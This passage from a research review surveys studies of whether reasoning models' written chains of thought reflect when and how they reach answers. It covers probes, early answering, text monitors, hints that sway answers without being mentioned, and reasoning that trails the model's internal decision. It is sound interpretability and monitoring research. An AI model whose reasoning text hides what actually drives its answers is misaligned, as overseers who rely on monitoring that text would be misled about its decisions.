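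The researchers also compared the probes with GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer, and judged whether the hint had caused the answer. Probes applied before the reasoning began distinguished motivated from aligned responses about as well as GPT-5-nano did with the whole text. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. For two of the three kinds of hint, the researchers had excluded reasoning that mentioned the hint, which removed the cases that were easiest to detect from the text. A stronger model than GPT-5-nano might also detect more motivated responses.

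*Motivated* is a yes-or-no label that applies only if the answer changes. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) labels its probe's examples by comparing the probability the model gives the suggested option with and without the hint. This comparison can detect when a hint makes an option more likely without changing the model's choice.

### From the hint to the answer

Another set of probes predicted which option the hint had suggested. For Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell to nearly the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The hint stays in the prompt, where later tokens can attend to it, so the dip does not mean that the model has lost it. Boppana and colleagues' single-token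 probes also did poorly in the middle of a text.

The model also does not always follow a hint that a probe can read. At the end of the reasoning, the probes for Qwen and Gemma could identify the suggested option with high accuracy even when the model had chosen a different one.

A hint can affect an answer gradually, through the reasoning, rather than fixing it at the start. *Thought Branches* (2025) took reasoning that a model had written while influenced by a hint it never mentioned, and added it sentence by sentence to the same question without the hint. Over 40 problems, the model gave the hinted answer more often as it received more of this reasoning, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint evidently influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in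 reasoning written with a hint.

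## Multiple choice: recall questions and graduate science questions

Multiple-choice benchmarks cover far more subjects than the yes-or-no tasks of Cox and colleagues, and researchers can still collect the answer, a single letter, after any sentence of the reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran early answering on eight of these benchmarks with a 175-billion-parameter assistant model from Anthropic, which wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. Later studies use harder questions and models that reason at much greater length.

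### How much the reasoning changes the answer

Lanham and colleagues sampled 100 pieces of reasoning for every question and counted how often the early answer matched the answer after the full text. Let m(x) be the share of matches when the model has a fraction x of its reasoning in front of it. The area over the curve (AOC) is the area between m and the 100% line:

AOC = ∫₀¹ (1 − m(x)) dx.

They calculated this area separately for reasoning of each length, then took an average that gave more weight to the more common lengths. If the reasoning never changes the answer, the AOC is 0. If 60% of early answers match the final answer before the first of four sentences, and the share rises to 70%, 80%, 90% and 100% with each sentence, the AOC is 0.2. A higher score means that more answers change, or that they change later.

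| Benchmark | Content | AOC | Direct accuracy | Gain from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 28% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from China's civil service exam | 0.26 | 42% | +1.0 |
| MMLU | Exam questions from 57 subjects | 0.12 | 68% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 71% | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 0.11 | 59% | +4.4 |
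| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.07 | 82% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder school science | 0.05 | 88% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | School science | 0.02 | 96% | +0.8 |

Reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers on AQuA, but fewer than 10% on each of the last three benchmarks. On ARC Easy, the model gets 96% of the questions right both with and without reasoning, so reasoning could have changed at most about 8% of its answers.

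The AOC is only loosely related to the gain in accuracy from reasoning. LogiQA has the second-highest AOC, but its accuracy barely improves, so the reasoning must have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected. Reasoning lowers accuracy on HellaSwag, yet it changes more answers there than on four benchmarks where it helps.

When Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with dots, accuracy did not improve on any benchmark and fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA. When another model paraphrased the reasoning, accuracy stayed about the same. Where reasoning helped this model, the benefit therefore seems to have come from the meaning of the sentences rather than from the extra tokens or the exact wording.

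### Larger models change fewer answers

Lanham and colleagues suggested two explanations for the high scores of AQuA and LogiQA. The model might depend on its reasoning because it can't answer the questions without it, or a logical task might make it clearer that the answer should follow from the written reasoning. To test whether the task alone was responsible, they gave the same eight benchmarks to models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters and measured how often each model gave the same answer with and without reasoning.

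The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the largest model on seven of the eight benchmarks, and more often than every other size on six. Smaller models gained little or nothing from reasoning, possibly because they weren't good enough at it. The researchers also controlled difficulty by testing sums of two to sixteen numbers. Direct and reasoned answers agreed more often in larger models and on easier sums. The answer to the same question can therefore depend on written reasoning in one model but not in another, which favours the first explanation.

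But direct and reasoned answers can also agree because a model has a habit of picking one letter. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the test on three families of open models and corrected for this habit. They asked for a second direct answer with the options in a different order, and divided one rate by the other:

normalised agreement = (same letter with and without reasoning) / (same letter after shuffling).

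With four options, a model that always picks A scores 100% / 100% = 1, and a model that guesses at random also scores 25% / 25% = 1. A model that always finds the right answer scores 100% / 25% = 4, because shuffling leaves that answer under the same letter only a quarter of the time.

After this correction, the smallest models no longer appeared to ignore their reasoning. Among the Llama 2 models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), agreement on the multiple-choice benchmarks still rose with size. But across models and benchmarks, the corrected measure followed accuracy closely (R² = 0.74, up from 0.025 before the correction), and Bentham and colleagues doubt that it measures anything else. Part of this correlation comes from the formula itself, because only a model that tracks the content of the options can score much above 1. Their doubt still applies to any claim that a capable model's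 reasoning is post-hoc just because the model also gets the answer right without it.

### Where an equals sign appears

MMLU combines questions about law and history with questions about physics and algebra, so its overall score hides differences between them. In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) separated the questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. Questions that met this condition accounted for up to 95% of the gain from reasoning on MMLU. On the rest, direct answers were almost as accurate as answers given after reasoning.

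The rule depends partly on what the model writes, so a question can fall into the first group just because the model's response includes a calculation. But the result fits a much broader pattern in 1,218 comparisons of direct and reasoned answers, which Sprague and colleagues collected from 110 papers. The average gain from reasoning was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking a sequence of coin flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across all other categories, accuracy was 56.8% with reasoning and 56.1% without.

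They also ran 14 models on 20 benchmarks, and used some of the mathematics and logic benchmarks to test whether writing helps more with planning a solution or with carrying it out. For example, one question gives a headcount of 48 that overstates the true number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The models first wrote a plan as a short computer program or a set of logical formulas. They then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to software to solve. Answering immediately after planning usually achieved only a small part of the gain from written reasoning. Working through the plan in writing did much better, and software usually did better still.

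This matches the results on chained arithmetic, where models used the numbers they had written down. The gain in accuracy alone doesn't show when an answer forms, though. If a model writes a page about a history question without becoming more accurate, its answer may have been settled by the first line or unsettled until the last.

### Three readings of the same text

Boppana and colleagues tracked the answer through the reasoning of two large open models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used two benchmarks with four options per question. MMLU-Redux is a version of MMLU with its errors marked, which left 5,280 usable questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

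Many MMLU questions require little more than recalling a definition. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) gives the example of a question on logical fallacies that a model can answer by remembering that *argumentum ad ignorantiam* is the appeal to ignorance. GPQA questions more often require several consecutive steps of scientific reasoning.

At each point in the text, Boppana and colleagues compared how well a probe, early answering and a monitor predicted the model's final answer. The monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the question and the text so far.

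The researchers instructed the monitor not to solve the question, not to treat discussion of an option as support for it, and to answer "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. These rules deliberately delay its predictions, because the researchers wanted to know what could be learned from the text itself. A monitor that used its own knowledge could guess most answers to easy questions before reading any reasoning.

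They call reasoning performative when the probe or the early answer is already correct and nearly certain before the answer appears in the text. They do not mean that the model is trying to deceive. Training rewarded it for correct answers and gave it little incentive to state them early.

### Why single-token probes failed

A linear probe on single tokens matched R1's final answer 31.85% of the time on MMLU-Redux, where guessing would give about 25%. An attention probe reached 87.98%. Both probes' figures are averages over all positions in the text, at each probe's best layer.

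The attention probe combines all the tokens so far. If h₁, …, h_T are their activations at one layer, its scores for the four options are

z = a₁ W h₁ + a₂ W h₂ + … + a_T W h_T,

where W turns the activations of a token into four scores. The weights a₁ to a_T add up to 1, and the probe calculates them from the activations with a second set of learned numbers. It can therefore give a large weight to the few tokens that carry information about the answer, and almost none to the rest.

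Boppana and colleagues infer that the model updates its answer at particular tokens, which later tokens can attend to, rather than keeping it in the activations of every token. The activations at a comma in the middle of a sentence about option C may therefore contain no trace of the final answer. Cox and colleagues avoided this problem by training and testing their linear probes at the same place, the colon before the reasoning.

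A more powerful probe could also be solving some of the questions itself. Boppana and colleagues trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.24%. This is weak evidence against that possibility, since a probe trained on random labels should fail on new questions whether or not a properly trained one solves some of them itself. Two other results are stronger evidence against it. The probe trained on MMLU-Redux matched R1's final answers on GPQA-Diamond 67.8% of the time without further training, and early answering, which needs no training, gave results similar to the probe's.

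### How fast the text catches up

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and early answering usually matched the final answer from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor was much less accurate until later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started lower and improved together. To put a number on the difference, the researchers divided each text into twentieths, smoothed the accuracy curves and compared their slopes:

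performativity rate = average of | slope of probe − slope of monitor |.

In a hypothetical case where both curves are straight lines, the probe's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.95 over the whole text and the monitor's rises from 0.35 to 0.95. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.60, so the rate is 0.60 − 0.15 = 0.45. Here the text greatly improves the monitor's accuracy but adds little to what the activations already contain. A rate near 0 means the two improve at about the same pace.

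| Model | Benchmark | Probe against monitor | Early answering against monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's rates on MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond differ greatly. GPT-OSS's rate on GPQA-Diamond is more than half its rate on MMLU-Redux, so much of its reasoning on graduate science also lags behind its activations. GPT-OSS writes fewer steps, which makes its slopes harder to estimate, and its probe transferred less well to GPQA-Diamond (50.7%). But early answering, which does not use the probe, gives nearly the same result.

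Because the rate compares slopes, it can miss a constant gap. If the probe were 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the rate would be zero. R1's score of 0.012 therefore does not mean that it starts reasoning about graduate questions without an answer. At the start of the reasoning, the probe, early answering, or both already matched the final answer on about 60% of those questions, compared with the 44% expected from two independent random guesses.

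### The same questions for smaller models

To see how model size affects the result, Boppana and colleagues gave MMLU-Redux to four distilled models, which are smaller Qwen models trained on R1's output. The table shows how often each model's best probe matched the model's final answer, averaged over the whole text.

| Parameters | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
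| 14 billion | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| 671 billion (R1 itself) | 88.0% |

The curves also differ in shape. For R1, probe accuracy is high almost immediately and then levels off. For the three middle sizes, it stays flat for most of the text and rises late. For the smallest model, it starts near chance and climbs steeply only in the second half. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the large model has memorised more of the answers, while a small one has to reason to reach them. They left GPQA-Diamond out of this comparison because it was so hard for the small models that they tended to choose the same letter repeatedly.

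The step from 32 to 671 billion parameters is also a change in training, because R1 is not a distilled model. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), distilled models were much less certain of their first answers to common-sense questions than other reasoning models were, with an average entropy of 0.59 against 0.13. Some of R1's lead may therefore not be due to its size. The probes for the distilled models were also less reliable, and for the 14-billion-parameter model they failed in most layers.

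Even so, the trend among the distilled models agrees with the findings three years earlier of Lanham and colleagues, who studied shorter reasoning and did not use probes. As models improve, they reach the answers to a fixed set of exam questions sooner in their reasoning and depend less on the text that follows.

### Two questions from MMLU

Boppana and colleagues illustrate performative and genuine reasoning with two of R1's responses, both to questions from MMLU-Redux. The first question mainly requires the model to recall a term from history. The probe's confidence in option B is above 90% before the reasoning starts. R1 then writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence does not change.

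The second question asks what Python 3 outputs for "print tuple[0]", where the first item in the tuple is the text "abcd". This command prints the item in Python 2 but is an error in Python 3, where "print" needs brackets. The probe at first predicts B, the Python 2 answer, and reaches about 90% after R1's reasoning has covered each option. At step 38, the reasoning mentions the difference between the two versions, and the text and the probe both move to C, the correct answer.

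The text of the first response would mislead a reader about when the model had its answer, but the second response is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on probes. For a while, the probe assigned high confidence to an answer that the model later rejected. The question required one fact about Python 3 and no calculation, yet R1 found that fact only after 37 steps of writing.

### Changes of mind in the text

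Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" could be empty habits picked up in training. To check, the researchers had Gemini mark each step in which R1 backtracked, expressed a sudden realisation or questioned its earlier reasoning. They then separated out the responses in which the probe was at least 90% confident from beginning to end. On MMLU-Redux, these made up 215 of R1's 522 responses, or 41%, so even on this benchmark most responses did not meet the strictest standard for performative reasoning.

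| Marked steps, per 100 steps | Confident throughout | Other responses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| GPT-OSS | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Reversals were about twice as common per step in responses where the model was not confident from start to finish, which supports the view that they often reflect real uncertainty. The paper's abstract goes further and says they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. But confident responses still contain reversals at nearly half the rate of the others, and at least those reversals look like habit.

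Reversals are a fair sign that a question was hard for the model, but they don't reliably show when its answer changed. On MMLU-Redux, R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a 20-point shift in the probe as at other times. On GPQA-Diamond there was no such link, and the results changed considerably when the researchers used a different window or threshold.

### Stopping when the probe is confident

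If a model already has its answer, it could save computation by stopping there. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending the reasoning as soon as the probe's confidence in one option passed a threshold and taking that option as the answer. The probe suits this use because its confidence is well calibrated for R1. When it is 80% confident, for example, it is right about 80% of the time.

Their published figures for the savings differ. The paper reports that a 95% threshold saves 80% of R1's tokens on MMLU-Redux and keeps 97% of its accuracy. For GPQA-Diamond, the abstract gives a saving of 30%, and the main text gives 40% with a looser threshold of 80%. The web page by Boppana and colleagues has lower figures for MMLU-Redux, including 67.7% for R1 at the same 95% threshold:

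| Model | Benchmark | Tokens saved | Share of original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 0.8% improvement for R1 on GPQA-Diamond amounts to about one question. On either set of figures, R1 writes well over half of its text on MMLU-Redux, and about a third of its text on GPQA-Diamond, after the probe has become confident. So even on hard questions, R1's responses end with text that rarely affects the result.

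The lost accuracy on MMLU-Redux comes from questions like the one about Python. With a 90% threshold, the rule could have stopped R1 at answer B, before it identified which version the question was about.

### Recall, computation or difficulty

Boppana and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may differ because MMLU mainly requires recall while GPQA requires several steps of reasoning, or because MMLU is easier for these models. Since the benchmarks differ in both ways, we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing them.

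The results by model size favour difficulty as the explanation, since the questions stay the same and only the model changes. But they do not rule out the first account. A model with 1.5 billion parameters may not have memorised a fact that R1 has, so a question that R1 can answer by recall may require the smaller model to eliminate options or reason from related facts.

Questions about obscure facts make a better test, because they are hard to answer but need no calculation. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning improved answers to factual questions that mostly required a single fact. Questions that the benchmark's creators had labelled as needing reasoning or several steps did not benefit noticeably more than simple ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives a likely reason. A model may have stored a fact that it fails to recall from the question alone, and writing down related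 details, such as a band's early years in Manchester, can help it find the answer.

The effect can be small. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling GPT-OSS 20B to think step by step raised its scores on two sets of trivia questions by only 1.1% and 1.3%, though this model already reasons without the instruction. Still, these studies show that recall does not always happen before the reasoning. Multiple-choice questions may make recall look more immediate than it is, because seeing the right answer among the options can help the model recall it. Models may also form answers in other formats, such as code or search queries, at different points.

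The division between recall and computation also does not hold for easy calculations. GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of Baherwani and colleagues' nested arithmetic problems directly, although each takes several successive steps.

Difficulty does not fully explain the results either, at least when measured by accuracy after reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-32B did far better on Xu and colleagues' cycle problems than on their GPQA questions, yet its direct answers beat guessing only on GPQA. Even when the model can't work through a whole graduate science question, it can use the familiar terms and answer options as clues, which the list of arrows in a cycle problem doesn't provide.

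## Whether a readable answer is a settled one

A model that weighs several options usually writes their names many times before it chooses one. Just before it writes "C", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that letter. A probe for the final answer can therefore succeed by detecting the next word when that word is the answer. Han and colleagues argue that researchers often treat this success as evidence that the model has decided, and they designed a test that separates signals of a decision from signals of the next word.

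### Two targets at the same token

Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of synthetic puzzles in which a model must follow a two-step chain to find the right candidate. Each candidate appears once, in the same role and at a random position, so the wording gives no clue to the answer.

Suppose a puzzle has five candidates, Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee and Eva, and the answer is Dee. The model writes: "The first rule points to Ben. Ben's entry leads to Dee, so the answer is Dee." The researchers record the activations at the token just before the first "Ben". At that token, the next name to be mentioned is Ben and the final answer is Dee. Using many such puzzles, they train two probes of the same design, one to predict the next name mentioned and the other to predict the final answer.

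Both probes give each candidate k a score and pick the highest:

s_k = (U · x) · (V · a_k).

Here x is the activations at the chosen token, and a_k is the model's representation of the candidate. The trained matrices U and V reduce each to four numbers, so the probe has little capacity to solve the puzzle itself.

With five candidates, guessing finds the final answer 20% of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate in this test, so a probe that had learned only to avoid the right answer would find it 25% of the time. Han and colleagues subtract these chance levels before they compare the two probes:

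gap = (next-mention accuracy − its chance level) − (final-answer accuracy − its chance level).

| Model and task | Responses | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 353 | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) | 69.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 308 | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) | 57.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 379 | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) | 51.1 |

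All the responses are correct. In the first two rows, the model has not yet named the right candidate. Only 61 logical deduction responses met that condition, so the third row also includes tokens after the answer appears.

These figures for Qwen3.5-4B come from its last layer, which has to produce the next word, but the gap also appears at layers 20, 24 and 28. At those layers, the probes found the next mention at least 90% of the time and the final answer at most 21.2% of the time. At layer 16 they found neither.

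### How late the answer appears

Han and colleagues also followed the final answer through Qwen3.5-4B's responses to the DecisionDepth puzzles:

| Where the probe reads | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 17.8% |
| Halfway through the reasoning | 18.1% |
| 16 tokens before the conclusion names the answer | 18.2% |
| 4 tokens before | 39.3% |
| 1 token before | 85.7% |
| 2 tokens after | 38.9% |

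The probe's accuracy falls by more than half within two tokens after the model writes its answer. This suggests that the probe isn't reading a decision the model carries forward from token to token, because its accuracy should then stay high. The model may still keep its answer at earlier tokens, as Boppana and colleagues infer for DeepSeek-R1, but a single-token probe would miss it there.

At the end of the prompt, the probe does no better than chance (18.0%). No probe of any size gets more than 19.3% of new puzzles right, although a larger one with 6.3 million parameters learned to label 95.9% of its training puzzles. Yet Qwen3.5-4B solves 98.7% of the puzzles after reasoning in writing. DecisionDepth therefore looks much like parity, where Xu and colleagues' probe also stayed at chance until the last step.

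The gap is limited evidence because the model has probably not found the answer when it names its first wrong candidate, so a final-answer probe should find nothing at that point. The experiment shows that the next mention is very easy to read, so a high score just before the answer is ambiguous. But it includes no case where a probe reported a decision the model had not made.

A weak probe could also have missed an answer that was there. To check, Han and colleagues added the right candidate's representation to Qwen3.5-4B's activations and retrained the probe. It then found the answer 97.5% of the time at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth of that strength and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% when they added nothing. Any representation of the answer already in the activations must therefore be weaker than the weakest signal they added, or take a different form.

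They also tried to test cause and effect. Their steering method failed its check, since it changed none of 400 answers even when they applied it just before the model wrote its answer. In an exploratory follow-up, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the second name in 70% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random place in the text. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no replacement. So on these puzzles, a model can name a different candidate midway and still reach the same answer.

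### What shuffled labels can and cannot catch

Older safeguards address a different problem, which is that a powerful probe may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict each word's part of speech. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can only memorise. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real labels is much weaker evidence about the model. The control score also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it dropped substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model. Researchers have since adapted such controls to reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving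 Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among activations from the same position in the text, so a probe gains nothing by detecting how far the reasoning has got. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compares its probe with a classifier trained on the text alone. Using activations from the first step, the probe predicted whether the reasoning would succeed with an AUC of 0.787, which was 0.197 higher than the text classifier's.

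None of these controls would reveal that a probe is reading the next word. The activations contain the next word, so a probe that detects it will beat any version trained on random labels. Only a second target at the same token can show which signal the probe has found.

Shuffled labels exposed a fault in one of Han and colleagues' experiments. On multiple-choice questions, a probe predicting which option DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B would mention next scored 79.4%, while the final-answer probe scored 30.3%. But a next-option probe trained on shuffled labels still scored 42.6%, above the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three remaining options. Models tend to discuss the options in order, which makes some letters more likely than others. The researchers do not count this experiment as support for their main result.

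### The opposite result on MMLU

Han and colleagues found that while Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about MMLU questions, its final answer was much easier to read than the option letter it would mention next. They used attention probes over the whole text so far, like the one Boppana and colleagues used on the same kind of question. They counted the first option letter within the following 64 tokens as the next mention. They tested the probes on 467 questions held out from training, wherever that letter differed from the model's final answer.

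The table shows how far each probe beat a baseline that always gives the most common letter.

| Layer | Next letter | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | +23.0 points | +62.8 points |
| 31 | +17.3 points | +57.6 points |

The final-answer probe predicted the model's answer rather than solving the questions itself. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the probe gave the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct letter 11.5% of the time. It also worked before the answer appeared in the text, beating the baseline by 40.2 points before the model had mentioned any option letter. On the 242 questions with readings both before and after the answer's first mention, the probe's accuracy rose from 73.1% before the mention to 90.0% after it. Copying the most recent letter in the text would have beaten the baseline by only 17.5 points.

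The size of the difference is harder to interpret, because each response has one final answer while the next letter keeps changing. A predictor limited to one letter per question, even one chosen with hindsight, could get every final answer right but only 57.7% of next letters. Han and colleagues therefore also divided each probe's gain by its largest possible gain. At layer 22, the final-answer probe achieved 86.8% of its possible gain and the next-letter probe 32.4%, so the final-answer probe still did better.

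### A comparison that failed

The DecisionDepth and MMLU experiments differed in the probe, the tokens it read, the kind of question and whether the model used its long reasoning mode. To find out which difference reversed the order, the researchers tried to run two models on both tasks with the MMLU procedure.

| Model | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No result | Final answer ahead by 35.6 points (layer 19) |
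| Qwen3-8B | No result | Final answer ahead by 39.8 points (layer 22) |

On DecisionDepth, the attention probes did not reliably learn to predict the next mention. With Qwen3.5-4B, only two of twelve reduced their error on the training data. With Qwen3-8B, one of the three main probes at each layer finished training with a larger error than it started with, and rules the researchers had set in advance did not allow any comparison. The activations may still contain the information, because a much smaller probe had predicted the next mention from Qwen3.5-4B almost perfectly on the same kind of puzzle, although from different tokens and with the long reasoning mode off.

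The MMLU result for Qwen3.5-4B is exploratory because one probe failed a preliminary training check and the researchers then wrote new rules for that part of the study. If the result holds, the choice of model can't fully explain which pattern appears, since Qwen3.5-4B shows both.

Two of the other differences seem especially likely to matter. The first is how far the probe is from the next answer. On DecisionDepth it reads the token directly before a name, while on MMLU the next letter may be 64 tokens away. If names become readable only in the last few tokens before the model writes them, as the answer did on DecisionDepth, most of the MMLU readings come too early to detect the next letter. The second is whether the model has an answer for the probe to read. The model may recall many MMLU answers from the question alone, but on DecisionDepth it seems to have no answer until it has worked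 through the chain. The probe's readings could then be correct on both tasks. The failed comparison leaves both explanations untested.

### Which earlier results are affected

Probes that read activations before the reasoning begins largely avoid this objection, because the model is not yet about to write its answer. These include the yes-or-no probes of Cox and colleagues, the lenses that Zahedi and colleagues used on the prompt, and the readings that Kudo and colleagues took from the question. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested the concern directly. Its main probes read a model's assessment of a social situation just before the model writes its judgement. When the researchers moved the probes back to the last token of the prompt, average accuracy rose slightly, from 71.1% to 73.8%.

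An answer that a probe can read before the model starts reasoning may still change. The model's judgements about anachronisms often changed when the reasoning was misleading.

Readings taken during the reasoning are more open to the objection that the probe is detecting the words the model is about to write. In the equation chains, the final answer becomes readable only shortly before the model writes it, so the probe could be picking up such a next-word signal. This does little harm to Kudo and colleagues' conclusion, because they claim only that the model works out the answer during the written reasoning and not before it. On parity, the jump to 0.97 after the last digit in Xu and colleagues' probe may also partly reflect the words that come next. But a next-word signal would make the score too high, so it can't explain why the score stayed near 0.5 until then.

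Boppana and colleagues average their MMLU scores over whole responses, in which R1 repeatedly names the options, so a probe could score well by detecting which option R1 is about to mention. But several of their results are hard to explain this way. Their best probes beat chance while R1 was still processing the question, and early answering, which involves no probe, gave similar results. On the question about a term from history, the probe's confidence in B held steady as R1 discussed the options, whereas a probe detecting the next mention would have shifted between them. Brief shifts in the middle of a response are weaker evidence that R1's answer has changed, since R1 may just be about to discuss a different option.

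A probe can also avoid the problem by predicting something other than the name of the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning after each sentence and used the model's early answers to sort the sentences into three stages: no confident answer yet, a confident answer that the model later drops, and its final answer. Their probes predict the stage from the activations. Knowing that the next word is "C" would not help such a probe much, because the model may name C as a passing guess or as its conclusion. The probe could still rely on wording that tends to accompany a conclusion, and a classifier trained on the text alone would help to detect this.

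## Competition mathematics and search puzzles

If researchers stop a model partway through a competition problem or a logic puzzle and make it answer, it often gives an answer it would later have dropped. Scalena and colleagues, whose probes sort sentences by the stage the answer has reached, used this method, called early answering, to find where the model switches to its final answer. They tested GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on four benchmarks: MATH-500 (high-school competition problems), AIME 2025 (a harder contest), ZebraLogic (puzzles about who lives in which house) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions).

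### The largest rise in confidence

After each sentence, the researchers recorded pᵢ, the probability that the model's early answer would start with the first token of its final answer. They call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁.

This can differ from the settling point, which is where the early answer last changes. In the following invented example, the model's final answer is 7.

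| Sentence | Early answer | Probability of 7 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 0.05 | |
| 1 | 4 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.80 | +0.70 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.40 | −0.45 |
| 5 | 7 | 0.95 | +0.55 |

The boundary is at sentence 2, but the settling point is at sentence 5 because the model briefly switches to 9. The boundary can also come after the settling point if the model first favours 7 by a narrow margin and becomes confident later.

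In the real responses, the largest rise is typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually stands out. That sentence comes 13–23% of the way through Gemma 4's text, depending on the benchmark, and 43–68% of the way through GPT-OSS 20B's.

Using only the first token can produce a false match when two answers start the same way. If the final answer is 49 and the model would currently output 420, the token "4" is likely even though the model hasn't reached 49. Scalena and colleagues discarded responses with such collisions. These made up 57% of Gemma 4's 90 responses on AIME but less than 1% of GPT-OSS 20B's 367, so Gemma 4's AIME result is based on about 39 responses.

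### Text before and after the boundary

To check that the earlier sentences matter more, the researchers altered numbers in the reasoning. When they altered a fifth of the numbers, 61% of answers stayed the same if the changes came before the boundary and 95% if they came after it. Dividing the text at any point would produce some difference, because changes to the later part leave the original calculation intact for the model to read. Most answers stayed the same even when the changes came earlier, perhaps because the question or other sentences repeated the correct numbers.

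Sentences that start with words like "wait" or "but" were about equally common on both sides of the boundary, so they don't show where in a response the answer forms.

Scalena and colleagues also used their probes to stop the reasoning early. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS 20B at the first sign of a final answer cut token use by 39% and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five such signs in a row cut token use by 26% and kept 98% of its accuracy. The same probe, trained only on MATH-500, cut token use by 35% on GPQA and 25% on AIME, but only 6% on ZebraLogic, where accuracy still fell from 97% to 86%. Either the probe works less well on logic puzzles, or the model needs nearly all of its text to solve them.

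### Trying candidates

Some puzzles have short solutions that are hard to find. In Countdown, a player has to combine a few numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, 467, 55 and 524 make 936 as (467 + 524) − 55. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) treats the game as a search tree. With four numbers, there are six pairs to combine first and four operations to choose from, then three pairs and four operations, then one pair and four operations:

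(6 × 4) × (3 × 4) × (1 × 4) = 1,152 paths.

Each path has only three operations, so the serial depth of a solution is three. In principle, a model could test many paths in parallel in one forward pass. A model that searches in writing tries candidates one after another and has to recognise when one works.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied how a model they had trained on Countdown checks its attempts. Disabling as few as three of the attention heads it uses for this, which copy information between tokens, could stop it from verifying its own answers. The model therefore relies on its activations to judge an attempt it has already written down.

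Early answering may reveal a similar search. Scalena and colleagues call an early answer that differs from the final one an intermediate guess. To exclude noise, they also ran a stricter count that required the model's confidence to pass a threshold:

τ = p₀ + α (pₙ − p₀).

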